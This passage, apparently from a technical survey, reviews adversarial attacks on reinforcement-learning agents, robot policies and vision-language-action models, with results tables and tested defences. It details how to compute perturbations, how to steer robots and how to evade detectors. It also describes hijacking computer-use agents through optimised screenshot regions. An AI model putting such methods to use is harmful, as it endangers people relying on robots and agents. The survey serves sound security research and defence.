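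Alternating training roughly doubles the number of environment steps and suits only algorithms that learn from fresh experience. SAC needs fewer steps because it reuses old experience, but that experience comes from earlier versions of the agent, so an attacker trained on it would learn to mislead those versions instead of the current one.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* removes the separate attacker. For a fixed policy, the attacker's value function is the victim's worst-case value function with the sign reversed, so one critic can serve both attacker and victim. The method, VALT, trains the agent's critic to estimate the return under continued attack and derives the perturbations from it. One version, VALT-EPS, mixes the worst perturbation a gradient search can find with random ones. The other, VALT-SOFT, trains a small model to favour observations that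 lead to low values. Neither version needs extra environment steps.

The table gives the lowest return under any attack in the paper's tests, with the number of training steps for HalfCheetah.

| Training | Steps, HalfCheetah | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 million | −128 | 871 | 540 | −404 |
| PPO with penalty | 5 million | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
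| ATLA | 10 million | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 10 million | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
| SAC | 1 million | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC with penalty | 1 million | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 1 million | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1 million | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

VALT-EPS was the most robust on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a tenth of the steps that ATLA used on HalfCheetah. The simple penalty did best on the other two robots, combined with SAC on Walker2d and with PPO on Ant. On Hopper, SAC without robust training beat every PPO variant, so the choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the defence.

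VALT also gives a white-box attacker a better critic. On HalfCheetah, four kinds of learned attacker left the VALT-EPS agent with returns between 5,216 and 5,707, while a plain gradient search that minimised the agent's own Q-values reduced its return to 4,647. The critic had already learned to account for later attacks, as in the last column of the ledge table, so searching over a single observation was enough to exploit it.

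## Perturbations computed in advance or on a substitute network

Most of the attacks described so far compute a gradient through the victim's network at every time step. If there isn't enough time for this between frames, the attacker can compute the perturbation before the episode starts. An attacker who doesn't know the network's parameters can compute the perturbation on a different network or estimate the gradient from the victim's outputs.

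### One perturbation for every frame

A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every observation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers. To apply it to a policy, the attacker records n observations while the victim runs undisturbed, then looks for the δ that maximises the average loss:

(1/n) Σ L(θ, oᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

*CIVA* (2026) uses this attack as a baseline against agents with a world model. It computes δ with PGD, where each step uses the input gradient averaged over a batch of recorded observations, and makes several passes through the whole recording. With MAD's loss, the search again has to start from a small random δ.

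Averaging the gradients weakens the attack. Suppose the gradients at three recorded observations are (3, −1), (2, −2) and (−2, −1). Their sum is (3, −4), so the one-step universal perturbation is (ε, −ε). It raises the loss by 4ε on each of the first two observations but lowers it by ε on the third, for a total increase of 7ε. A separate perturbation for each observation would have raised the total by 11ε. Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, so the method works best when the observations are similar, as the frames of an Atari game are.

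*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that averages the gradients over the first frames of an episode and adds the resulting perturbation to all later frames. Tekgul and Marchal call this attack OSFW. They extended it to OSFW(U), which computes the perturbation once from a recorded episode and reuses it in every later game.

They also designed two attacks that optimise the perturbation more thoroughly. UAP-S keeps the recorded observations in which the Q-values differ most between actions. It tries the current perturbation on each one in turn, and if the action doesn't change, DeepFool finds the smallest addition that changes it. The search stops once the perturbation changes the action on 95% of these observations. UAP-O works the same way but uses one perturbation for all four frames of the stack, whereas UAP-S computes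 a different one for each position. Only UAP-O's perturbation remains correct as a frame moves down the stack. An attacker who cannot write to the agent's memory would therefore need UAP-O, unless the agent builds each stack from four new frames.

### Damage and timing

Tekgul and Marchal tested the attacks on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, with agents trained by DQN, PPO and A2C. The table gives average scores for the DQN agents at ε = 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels) and the timings for Pong.

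| Attack | Preparation | Time per frame during the game | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21 | 34 |
| FGSM, recomputed at every step | None | 1.3 ms | −21 | 0 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms | −21 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21 | 0.5 |

Averaged over the three Pong agents, FGSM took 1.8 ms per frame, almost 70 times as long as adding a stored perturbation. Atari frames arrive 16.7 ms apart, so FGSM was still fast enough on the graphics processor in these tests. Its main practical drawback was that it changed frames already in the agent's memory. Ten-step PGD would take roughly 13 ms per frame for the DQN agent and 21 ms for the other two agents, so it would be too slow for those two. The original OSFW needed 5 to 7 seconds in the middle of each game, during which the agent makes about a hundred decisions.

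FGSM did the most damage overall, as expected, because it tailors the perturbation to each observation. UAP-S was usually second, and cut the return by more than half in all nine combinations of game and algorithm once ε reached 0.004, about one grey level. At ε = 0.01, all the attacks completely destroyed the agents' performance, except against the PPO agent in Freeway. On two simulated robots, the attacks needed an ε of about 0.2, partly because they minimised the critic's V(s′), which often fails to produce harmful actions.

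The DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained for robustness, with bounds at 1/255, kept their full scores under the universal attacks at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.02, the attacks reduced the Pong agent's score from 21 to about −21 but hardly changed the Freeway agent's.

A defence called Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from earlier ones and compares the policy's actions on the predicted and received frames. In Pong at ε = 0.01, it restored the score to the full 21 under FGSM but only to about 0.7 under UAP-S, and it had no effect against OSFW(U). The comparison is less useful against the latter two attacks, possibly because a constant perturbation is also present in the earlier frames.

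Tekgul and Marchal propose a detector, AD³, that uses the agent's actions instead of the images. For Pong, it learns from 12 undisturbed games how often each action follows each other action, and sets an alarm threshold from 24 more. During a new game, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current frequencies and the learned ones, starting after 400 steps. It detected all five attacks in Pong without a false alarm, and was equally accurate in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack in Freeway. It was less accurate in Breakout, where an attacked agent often loses before the detector has enough actions to analyze.

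An attacker could evade AD³ by perturbing only a few steps. An alarm also helps only if the agent can safely stop. In the Pong tests, the agent avoided a loss by suspending the game, but a car on a motorway has to keep driving. Hussenot and colleagues raise this problem for detectors in general.

### CopyCAT: one mask for each action

A single universal perturbation can make an agent play badly, but it gives the attacker little control over what the agent does instead. CopyCAT, the attack by Hussenot and colleagues, uses one precomputed mask for each action. For action a, the attacker looks for the mask δₐ that maximises

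average over recorded observations of [log π(a | xₜ + δₐ, earlier frames) − α‖δₐ‖₂], with ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε

The first term makes the victim choose a, whatever the frame xₜ shows, and the second keeps the mask small. The paper prints a plus sign before α but describes the second term as a penalty. The recordings contain 10,000 observations. The search alternates gradient steps with projections, as PGD does.

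During the game, the attacker runs a second policy, the target policy, on the true observation and computes no gradients. If the target policy chooses "left", the attacker adds the mask for "left" to the newest frame, and the victim then goes left. An Atari game requires at most 18 masks.

Hussenot and colleagues tested how much control this gives by trying to make DQN agents imitate Rainbow, a stronger player, in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. A successful attack should raise the DQN agent's score to Rainbow's, which disruption alone could not do. CopyCAT made the agent take the intended action more than 99% of the time, and the agent's score reached Rainbow's. A targeted version of FGSM, recomputed for every frame, succeeded at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders and never raised the agent's score to Rainbow's.

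Even an 85% success rate was not enough to reproduce the target's score. If successes were independent, an attacker with that rate would control ten decisions in a row only about 20% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time at a 99% rate.

The fixed masks beat the perturbations that FGSM tailored to each frame, but FGSM takes a single gradient step, while each mask is the result of a long optimisation. A perfect per-frame attacker would do at least as well as CopyCAT, since it could always choose the mask CopyCAT uses. The masks also worked even though the earlier frames were clean in the training recordings and contain other masks during an attack.

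### Why a perturbation works on another network

An attacker who cannot read the victim's parameters can train a substitute network and compute the perturbation on that. Let g be the victim's input gradient and h the substitute's. The attacker uses δ = ε · sign(h), which changes the victim's loss by approximately

ε Σ gᵢ · sign(hᵢ)

If the entries of g are equal in magnitude and the two gradients have the same sign in a share p of them, the attack has 2p − 1 times the effect of a white-box attack. With p = 0.6, the attacker gets 20% of the white-box effect and needs five times the budget to match it. For the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent, random signs typically achieve only 0.6% of the white-box effect. Even a rather poor substitute can therefore be far more useful than noise.

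The signs agree more often than chance because both networks have learned to use similar features. For example, any good Pong policy has to locate the ball and the paddles.

To test transfer, Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on a policy trained with the same algorithm as the victim but from different random starting weights, and then on a policy trained with a different algorithm. The attacks were weaker with different starting weights than with the victim's own, and weaker still with a different algorithm, but in most games even the attacks from a different algorithm reduced the return substantially, especially at larger budgets. With 1-norm perturbations, transfer between algorithms was nearly as effective as using the victim's own weights. Such a perturbation can add a fake ball, for example, which probably misleads any policy that tracks the ball.

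Transfer also depends on the task. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations, with a budget of 16 grey levels, for robot-arm policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. Each cell gives the percentage of successful attempts at lifting a cube, followed by the percentage for moving a can. The last column gives these percentages under the most harmful perturbation from any other algorithm.

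| Victim | No attack | Random noise | Victim's own weights | Same algorithm, other weights | Different algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation network | 97 / 76 | 100 / 72 | 7 / 0 | 77 / 2 | 93 / 1 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM-GMM) | 95 / 90 | 41 / 83 | 0 / 5 | 23 / 48 | 11 / 11 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 47 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 99 / 31 |
| Transformer (VQ-BeT) | 100 / 97 | 100 / 93 | 41 / 1 | 100 / 30 | 99 / 50 |

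Without the exact weights, the attack was nearly harmless to three of the four policies on the lifting task. On the can-moving task, which requires more precision, the attack often worked without them. Kalra and colleagues report that perturbations computed on a policy trained with another algorithm cut success at lifting by up to 88%. The largest drop was in the recurrent network, whose success rate fell to 41% under random noise alone, so transfer explains only part of it. The policies all use the same type of image encoder, and perturbations might transfer less well between policies with different types.

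### Substitutes trained on intercepted signals

To train a substitute policy as Huang and colleagues did, an attacker needs access to the game or simulator. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker has no such access and can only intercept signals between the victim and its environment. The substitute's task depends on which signals are available:

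- With observations alone, a "psychic" network learns to predict the next frame.
- With observations and rewards, an "assessor" learns to predict the discounted future reward.
- With observations and actions, an "imitator" learns to predict the victim's next action.

The attacker then computes FGSM perturbations on this network and adds them to the victim's observations. The psychic outputs an image, while the victim outputs an action. But to predict the next frame, the psychic has to track moving objects, including the one the agent controls, so its input gradient partly resembles the victim's.

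Inkawhich and colleagues tested DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small random noise alone considerably harmed ordinary agents, so they trained the victims to withstand it before testing transfer. The imitator was about as effective as a substitute trained in the victim's own environment, so an attacker who can intercept actions loses little by not having access to that environment. The assessor usually needed larger perturbations, and the psychic was generally weaker still. In Breakout, however, the psychic roughly matched the imitator, because few things move unpredictably and the change from one frame to the next reveals the agent's action.

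Taking many gradient steps with momentum worked little better than taking one. The extra steps follow details of the substitute's loss that the victim doesn't share. An attacker without the victim's weights may therefore gain less from extra computation than a white-box attacker.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can query the victim can also estimate its gradient without a substitute. Xiao and colleagues use finite differences. For each pixel i, the attacker makes one query with the pixel slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker:

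∂L/∂oᵢ ≈ [L(o + ηeᵢ) − L(o − ηeᵢ)] / 2η

Here η is the small change in brightness and eᵢ selects pixel i. An image of 84 by 84 pixels needs 2 × 7,056 = 14,112 queries, and a stack of four images needs 56,448. The victim policy must also return Q-values or probabilities. If it returns only its chosen action, both queries will almost always produce the same action and the estimate will be zero.

Large gradients tend to cluster in parts of an image, so Xiao and colleagues start with a random sample of pixels and then examine the neighbours of those with large gradients. The search took about 1,200 queries per image for 10 rounds and 6,000 for 100, and caused damage similar to the full method's in a driving simulator.

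At 60 frames a second, even 1,200 queries per frame would mean more than 70,000 queries a second. A universal perturbation makes the attack more practical. The attacker estimates gradients for a few early frames, averages them, and adds the result to all later frames. Frames whose Q-values varied widely between actions were the most useful. In Pong, selecting two of the first ten frames was enough for a strong attack. The attacker still has to query the policy on thousands of altered images without the victim acting on them, which suggests access to a separate copy or an online service. *SEBA* (2025) aims to reduce the number of queries by training a perturbation generator using a substitute critic and a learned world model.

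### An attack learned from 20 recordings

Fan and colleagues assume an attacker who makes no queries and has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour from the victim. The attacker also needs a matching environment, such as a simulator of the same task, and its task rewards. From these, the attacker trains three networks:

- A dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.
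- A constraint model c learns to output −1 for observations from the safe recordings and +1 for those from the attacker's own, less careful policy.
- A substitute policy π̂ learns the task in the matching environment, with a penalty for observations that c rates as unsafe.

At each step, the attacker takes 25 gradient steps to maximise

c(f(o, π̂(o + δ)))

As in the critic-based attacks, only the policy receives the perturbed observation. The attacker then shows o + δ to the victim.

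The tests covered five simulated driving and flying tasks, each with three budgets. At the largest budgets, the average safety cost per episode rose from 0.1 to 257 for a car that must stay within a speed limit and a corridor, and from 0 to 256 for a drone on the same task. The attack did more damage than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 tests. In 7 tests, it also did more damage than attacks with access to the victim's critics. Those critics again seem to have guided the search poorly.

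A test on a small wheeled robot directly measured how much the attack weakens without read access to the victim. The measure was the percentage of steps in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. This was 82% with the victim's gradients and 65% with the substitute's, though only five runs used the victim's gradients, so the difference could be due to chance. For MAD, the percentage fell much more, from 84% to 35%. The substitute-based attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random perturbations of the same size did so in none of five.

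Keeping the victim's recordings secret would not prevent the attack. In tests with 11 pairs of policies, Fan and colleagues replaced the victim's recordings with those of another safe policy for the same task, and the median damage barely changed.

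## Policies made of several stages: encoders, action tokens, denoising and planners

Most of the policies described so far are single networks that turn an observation directly into Q-values, probabilities or controls. In many recent robot policies, one network compresses the camera image, another interprets an instruction or predicts what will happen next, and a further step converts the result into movements.

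Backpropagation works across several networks as well as within one. If an encoder E turns the observation into a list of features z = E(o), and later stages turn z into a loss, the chain rule gives

∇ₒL = Jᵀ ∇_zL

where J contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel. The difficulty comes from stages without a useful derivative, for example because they pick the best of several options or run ordinary program code. The attacker can then define a loss on something the policy computes before that stage, or estimate the effect of the later stages by trial and error.

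### Action tokens

A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Many VLA models are language models trained to output actions as well as words. Their designers divide the range of each control into intervals and assign each interval a token, the unit of a language model's input and output. OpenVLA, an open model that researchers often attack, outputs seven such tokens per step to control a robot arm.

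Two operations block the gradient. The model picks one token from a list of probabilities, and it reads that token before choosing the next one. An attacker avoids both by using the probabilities themselves and supplying the earlier tokens. To make the model output the sequence t₁ to tₘ under the instruction ℓ, the attacker minimises

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | o + δ, ℓ, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The model would not have produced these earlier tokens from the clean image. But if the attack makes each target token the most likely one given the target tokens before it, a model that always picks the most likely token will produce the whole target sequence on its own.

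This loss treats all wrong tokens alike, although neighbouring intervals stand for almost the same movement. An attacker who wants the arm to move as far off course as possible can instead base the loss on the average movement Σ pₖvₖ, where vₖ is the movement that token k stands for. Unlike the selected token, this average changes smoothly with the image.

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make robots stop. For OpenVLA, the target was a token that means "do nothing", and for SpatialVLA and π0, it was the token that ends an action sequence. A robot that stands still also keeps its camera still, so the perturbation continues to fit the image.

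The attacker knows the model's parameters but not the user's instruction, so Wang and Li's team summed the image gradients for several instructions, much as an attacker sums gradients over several frames to compute a universal perturbation. The full method also replaces words with synonyms to find wordings that make the attack less effective, then optimises the image against those wordings. The table shows the attacks' success rates in percent on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a budget of ε = 4/255 under the ∞-norm.

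| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, one instruction | 17.0 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| PGD, several instructions | 92.0 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| PGD, several instructions written by a language model | 93.4 | 70.1 | 49.1 |
| Full method | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using several varied instructions. The synonym search added 2 to 3 points on OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, and about 11 on π0. A tester who ran PGD with a single instruction would have greatly underestimated how easy these models are to stop.

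*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) reports OpenVLA's success in whole LIBERO episodes under a ten-step PGD attack with different perturbation budgets. On one group of tasks, the model succeeded in all six episodes without an attack, five at 2/255, four at 4/255, two at 8/255 and none at 16/255. Six episodes per budget are too few for precise rates, but success fell with each increase in the budget.

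AI agents that operate a computer work in a similar way. The observation is a screenshot, and the model writes its clicks and keystrokes as text, which a parser converts into commands. An attacker can't differentiate through the parser or the computer's response. *AgentHijack* (2026) instead describes an attack that targets a string the parser would turn into the attacker's command. The attacker optimises part of the screenshot to make the model likely to write this string, then must run the agent to see whether the command has the intended effect. A small error matters more here than with a robot arm, because a slightly wrong torque still moves the arm, while a misspelt command may do nothing.

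*MIP against Agent* (2025) adds that an attacker usually controls only part of the screen, such as an image posted on social media. Its attack therefore perturbs only a region of the screenshot, and it also limits the perturbation's ∞-norm.

### Repeated denoising

A diffusion policy starts with random noise and passes it through the same network several times. Each pass uses features of the camera image to remove some of the noise, until a short sequence of movements remains. Flow matching is a related method that moves the noise along a learned path. π0 normally uses flow matching, but one version uses action tokens.

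*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) presented the first white-box attacks designed for diffusion policies. It identifies the long chain of denoising steps and the randomness as the main difficulties. The attacker can still compute a gradient despite both, by treating all the denoising steps as one long network and backpropagating through it. The computation required grows with the number of steps.

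One might expect the denoising to remove the effect of a perturbation along with the noise. A simple example shows why it doesn't. Suppose each step moves a control a halfway towards a value μ that depends on the image:

a ← a + ½(μ − a)

After five steps, the control is 31/32 of μ plus 1/32 of the random starting value. If the perturbation shifts μ by 0.1, the final control shifts by about 0.097. Extra steps only bring the control closer to the shifted μ, because every step uses the same perturbed features.

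Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, used this approach to steer robots by remote control. They backpropagated through DDIM, a sampling method that takes 3 to 8 steps instead of the original method's 100, and through the corresponding steps of flow-matching policies. For each of four directions, they optimised one perturbation over many recorded observations to maximise the average movement in that direction. Each perturbation covered a quarter of the image and could change pixel values by up to 64/255.

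The attack used the victim's gradients in advance but not while the robot was moving. The perturbations moved the robot in the intended direction at least 98% of the time in the block-pushing and simulated drone tasks, 66–70% of the time for a simulated indoor robot, and 75–97% of the time for a real wheeled robot. A human operator then watched the robot and switched between the four perturbations. Operators reached their chosen targets in every trial, even when the perturbations worked only about two-thirds of the time, because they could correct any drift.

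Yin and colleagues also tried a more obvious objective, which failed in all four tasks. They moved the goal, recorded the actions the policy would take, and looked for a perturbation that produced the same actions. But the policy often couldn't reach a goal in an unfamiliar place, so those actions were a poor target.

### A surgical robot attacked through its video stream

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on three kinds of policy in 620 trials with a physical surgical robot. The robot either removed a piece of foam representing dead tissue or pushed a needle through artificial skin. The three policies were a diffusion policy, π0, and ACT, which is a transformer that outputs a sequence of movements without denoising. The attacker could alter the camera images in transit over the network but not the robot's joint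 readings.

Each of the three attacks requires the policy's weights, but they differ in what else the attacker needs:

- The offline attack uses the training data to compute one universal perturbation.
- The online attack uses the current image and runs PGD on it.
- The photometric attack uses the training data to train a small generator network, which then perturbs each current image in a single pass. It has no norm limit. A penalty instead keeps the altered image close to one with a different brightness, contrast or gamma (the curve that relates pixel values to brightness).

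With a the clean action, a′ the action under attack and b an offset chosen by the attacker for each joint, the two objectives were

disruptive: maximise ‖a′ − a‖²

steering: minimise ‖a′ − (a + b)‖²

The table gives the number of successes in ten trials under the disruptive attacks, first for the foam and then for the needle.

| Attack | ACT | Diffusion policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 / 6 | 9 / 7 | 7 / 5 |
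| Random noise | 9 / 5 | 8 / 7 | 6 / 5 |
| Offline | 6 / 1 | 5 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| Online (PGD) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Photometric | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The steering attacks also caused most trials to fail, but there is little evidence that they steered the robot. PGD changed the target joint's movement by −1.1% to +0.8% of its normal size, where a negative number means the wrong direction. The photometric attack did best, with changes of 2–5% in the foam task and less than 1% in the needle task. Jin and colleagues argue that small shifts can add up over many steps. Even so, a fall in the success rate doesn't prove that an attacker controls the robot.

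The long denoising chain made PGD slow against the diffusion policy. It took nearly 5 seconds per image, compared with about 0.1 seconds against ACT. The photometric attack took at most 20 milliseconds per image. PGD's delay was visible in the video. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the attacks and noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds on average, the photometric attack after 5.2 seconds and the offline attack after 6.3 seconds.

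Jin and colleagues tested two defences on ACT in the foam task. Compressing the images as JPEGs raised successes from 6 to 8 under the offline attack and from 0 to 3 under PGD, but made no difference under the photometric attack. Compression easily removes small pixel changes but preserves a change in overall brightness. Training on perturbed images reduced successes without an attack from 9 to 3.

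### Attacks on the image encoder alone

An attacker can also target the encoder alone, pushing its output as far as possible from the clean features, for example by maximising ‖E(o + δ) − E(o)‖². This requires only the encoder's parameters and much less computation, because it skips the language model, which is usually far larger than the encoder. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that six gradient steps on the visual features, with a budget of 4/255, reduced success to nearly zero on some groups of LIBERO tasks.

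Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the idea to 50×50-pixel patches in 224×224-pixel images. One part of their loss pushes the image features away from their clean values, and the other changes how closely those features match the features of the instruction's words. The table shows the percentage of failed LIBERO tasks, averaged over the four groups.

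| Model | No patch | Patch of random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25 | 47 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3 | 14 | 65 |
| π0 | 15 | 19 | 46 |

Two older patch attacks that compute gradients through all of OpenVLA made 97% of tasks fail, so the gradients from the language model gave the attacker no advantage.

The patches looked somewhat like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, which is visible in nearly every training image. π0 may be more robust because its training included wrist-camera images from the beginning. But the three models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

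One defence retrains OpenVLA's encoder to produce the same features with and without a patch. This reduced the failure rate under its designers' own attack from 100% to 66%. Without an attack, the failure rate rose by less than two percentage points. An older attack that was not used in the retraining still caused 78% of tasks to fail.

Pushing the features far from their clean values disrupts the robot but doesn't let the attacker choose what it does. To control the robot's behavior, the attacker needs target features whose effect is known in advance, such as the encoder's output for a real picture of a different scene.

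### A planner misled about its goal

In November 2026, Bhosikar and colleagues used such a picture to attack LeWorldModel, a world model that plans by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers its encoder produces. The user provides a picture of the desired result, and the robot then repeats the following steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into embeddings of 192 numbers each.
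2. The planner draws 300 random sequences of actions.
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the embedding ẑ that each sequence would lead to.
4. The planner calculates the cost ‖ẑ − z_g‖² of each sequence, where z_g is the embedding of the goal picture. It draws new sequences similar to the cheapest ones and repeats the search 30 times.
5. The robot carries out the best sequence and plans again.

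The gradient can pass through the encoder and the predictor, but not usefully through the drawing and ranking of random sequences. The attacker doesn't need a gradient through that step, because if the goal picture has the embedding of a different scene, a correctly working planner will work towards that scene instead.

The main test was Push-T, a simulated task in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position. The attacker renders the goal scene again with the block moved by about 17 pixels, twice the tolerance for success, and computes the embedding z* of this false scene. The attack then looks for an image o′ that looks like the true goal picture o but has the false embedding:

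minimise ‖E(o′) − z*‖², with ‖o′ − o‖∞ ≤ 4/255

The search takes 100 PGD steps of size ε/10 from a random starting point. It then rounds the pixels to whole grey levels, takes 20 more steps that each change pixels by a whole level, and keeps the best image found. The result is an 8-bit image, so the attack still works after the rounding that would erase the Atari perturbations of 2017. The search takes about half a second on one graphics processor, and the attacker needs to run it only once, before the episode starts.

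A low loss doesn't prove that the encoder has encoded the wrong position for the block, so Bhosikar and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate positions from clean embeddings and didn't use it in the attack. At 4/255, its estimate of the block's position was nearer to the false position than the true one in 73% of scenes, while its estimate of the agent's position shifted by about 6 pixels. At 8/255, the block's estimated position was nearer to the false one in 98% of scenes.

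The planner succeeded in 87% of 300 episodes with the true goal picture and in 32% with the perturbed one. The table also covers LeWorldModel's three other standard tasks, with 250 episodes each. The last column gives the success rate when the planner receives an unperturbed picture of the false scene. All figures are percentages.

| Task | What the attacker moves | No attack | Random noise, 8/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | False scene |
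|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Block | 87.0 | 87.7 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| Two-Room | Agent | 86.0 | 87.2 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 38.4 |
| Reacher | Robot arm | 61.2 | 60.4 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Cube | Cube | 70.0 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.6 |

Random noise was harmless even at twice the budget. In Push-T, moving the block by one pixel shifts the embedding by 0.82 on average. The noise shifted it by at most 0.42, about as much as moving the block half a pixel, whereas the attack needs a shift of 7 to 18.

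Most of the failures were also of the kind the attacker intended. At 8/255, the block finished nearer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes, compared with 6% at 1/255.

The attack affected Cube less, although it changed Cube's embeddings just as much. In 73% of Cube episodes, the cube started close enough to its goal. In the others, the planner succeeded only 39% of the time without an attack, so the attack had fewer successes to prevent.

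Perturbing the live camera images in Push-T was about as damaging as perturbing the goal picture, with 35% success at 4/255. The perturbation makes the block appear to be somewhere else, so the planner stops pushing at the wrong moment. Attacking the live images requires a new perturbation each time the robot plans.

The false scene has to look like the images the encoder saw in training. For Reacher, Bhosikar and colleagues' renderer drew the chequered floor slightly out of position. Even without an attack, replacing the goal picture with a new rendering of the same scene cut success from 56% to 27%, so they took the false scenes for this task from real recordings. In Push-T, where the renderer was accurate, a new rendering of the true goal left success at 85%.

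Checks of the weights can't detect this attack, but LeWorldModel also has a runtime check called surprise, which measures how far the latest embedding is from the one the predictor expected. It gave these results in Push-T at 4/255, with the alarm set to go off in 5% of clean recordings:

- When the attacker perturbed a single camera image, the alarm went off every time, because the block seemed to jump.
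- When the attacker perturbed every camera image consistently, the alarm went off in 57% of recordings.
- When the attacker perturbed the goal picture, the alarm could not react at all, because the predictor never predicts that picture.

Bhosikar and colleagues also tried detecting attacks with SIGReg, a measure used in training to keep the embeddings spread out in a normal distribution. This did not work, because it flagged between 49% and 100% of clean batches that contained little movement. They suggest checking whether the goal picture is consistent with the first camera image, but did not test this.

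The attack uses the gradients of a public encoder and requires the ability to render a false scene. All the experiments were run in simulation and added perturbations directly to the image files.

### Patches and physical robots

A norm limit lets the attacker change every pixel a little. A patch lets the attacker change a few pixels as much as they like. If the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the policy receives

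o′ = (1 − m) ⊙ o + m ⊙ q

where q is the content of the patch and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The patch of Xu and colleagues covers 5% of the image. Its 7,500 colour values can each change by up to 1, for a total of 7,500. An ∞-norm budget of 4/255 over all 150,528 values of the same image allows a total change of only about 2,360. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore not directly comparable. (The attack of Yin and colleagues has both limits.)

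A printed patch appears at different sizes and angles as the robot moves. During optimisation, the attacker therefore inserts the patch into many recorded images, varying its position and distortion, and averages the gradients.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested a printed patch 18 centimetres wide on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. The patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in another, with each rate measured over 50 trials. The attack used the victim model's internals, including gradients, but only images from the start of an episode. One part of the loss draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and the other bends the arm's path.

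In simulation, a patch optimised on the first 30 images made 81% of LIBERO tasks fail. JPEG compression only reduced this to 79%, because a patch doesn't depend on tiny differences between pixels.

Han and colleagues tested their optimised patch on a real arm by putting it in view, removing it and putting it back. The arm stopped, resumed its task and stopped again. This shows that the patch caused the stops, but not how often it would work. Unlike their simulated tests, these physical trials compared the patch only with an empty scene, not with an ordinary picture.

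Han and colleagues also ran their attack without the victim's gradients. They create the patch with an image generator, which keeps it natural-looking, and adjust the generator's internal representation. Without gradients, they try 2,048 random variations of that representation at each step, observe the victim's actions, and move towards the variations that bring those actions closer to the target. Over 100 steps, this takes about 200,000 variations per patch. In simulation, OpenVLA then failed in 86% of tasks, compared with 100% when the attacker had gradients. A gradient-free search over the pixels caused only 42% of tasks to fail, hardly more than the 39.5% that failed with an ordinary picture. With gradients, a patch covering 2% of the image caused 77% of tasks to fail, and one covering 5% caused 99% to fail.

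Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used no gradients from the victim either. They optimised the surface pattern of a ball of 3-centimetre radius placed in the robot's workspace. At each step, they added a small random change to all the pattern's colour values, subtracted the same change from the original values, and compared how the robot behaved in the two cases. This method also lets the attacker include task failure, which has no derivative, in the loss. The optimisation took about a week.

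They then made the ball and tested it on a real two-armed robot in five tasks. Average success fell from 60% to 28% for π0 and from 43% to 18% for RDT, a diffusion-based model, again compared with a scene without the object. The pattern has 49,152 colour values, but the search in simulation ran the robot only about 1,000 times for each pair of model and task. A plain ball would therefore have been an important control, to test whether the ball's presence alone was enough to lower success.
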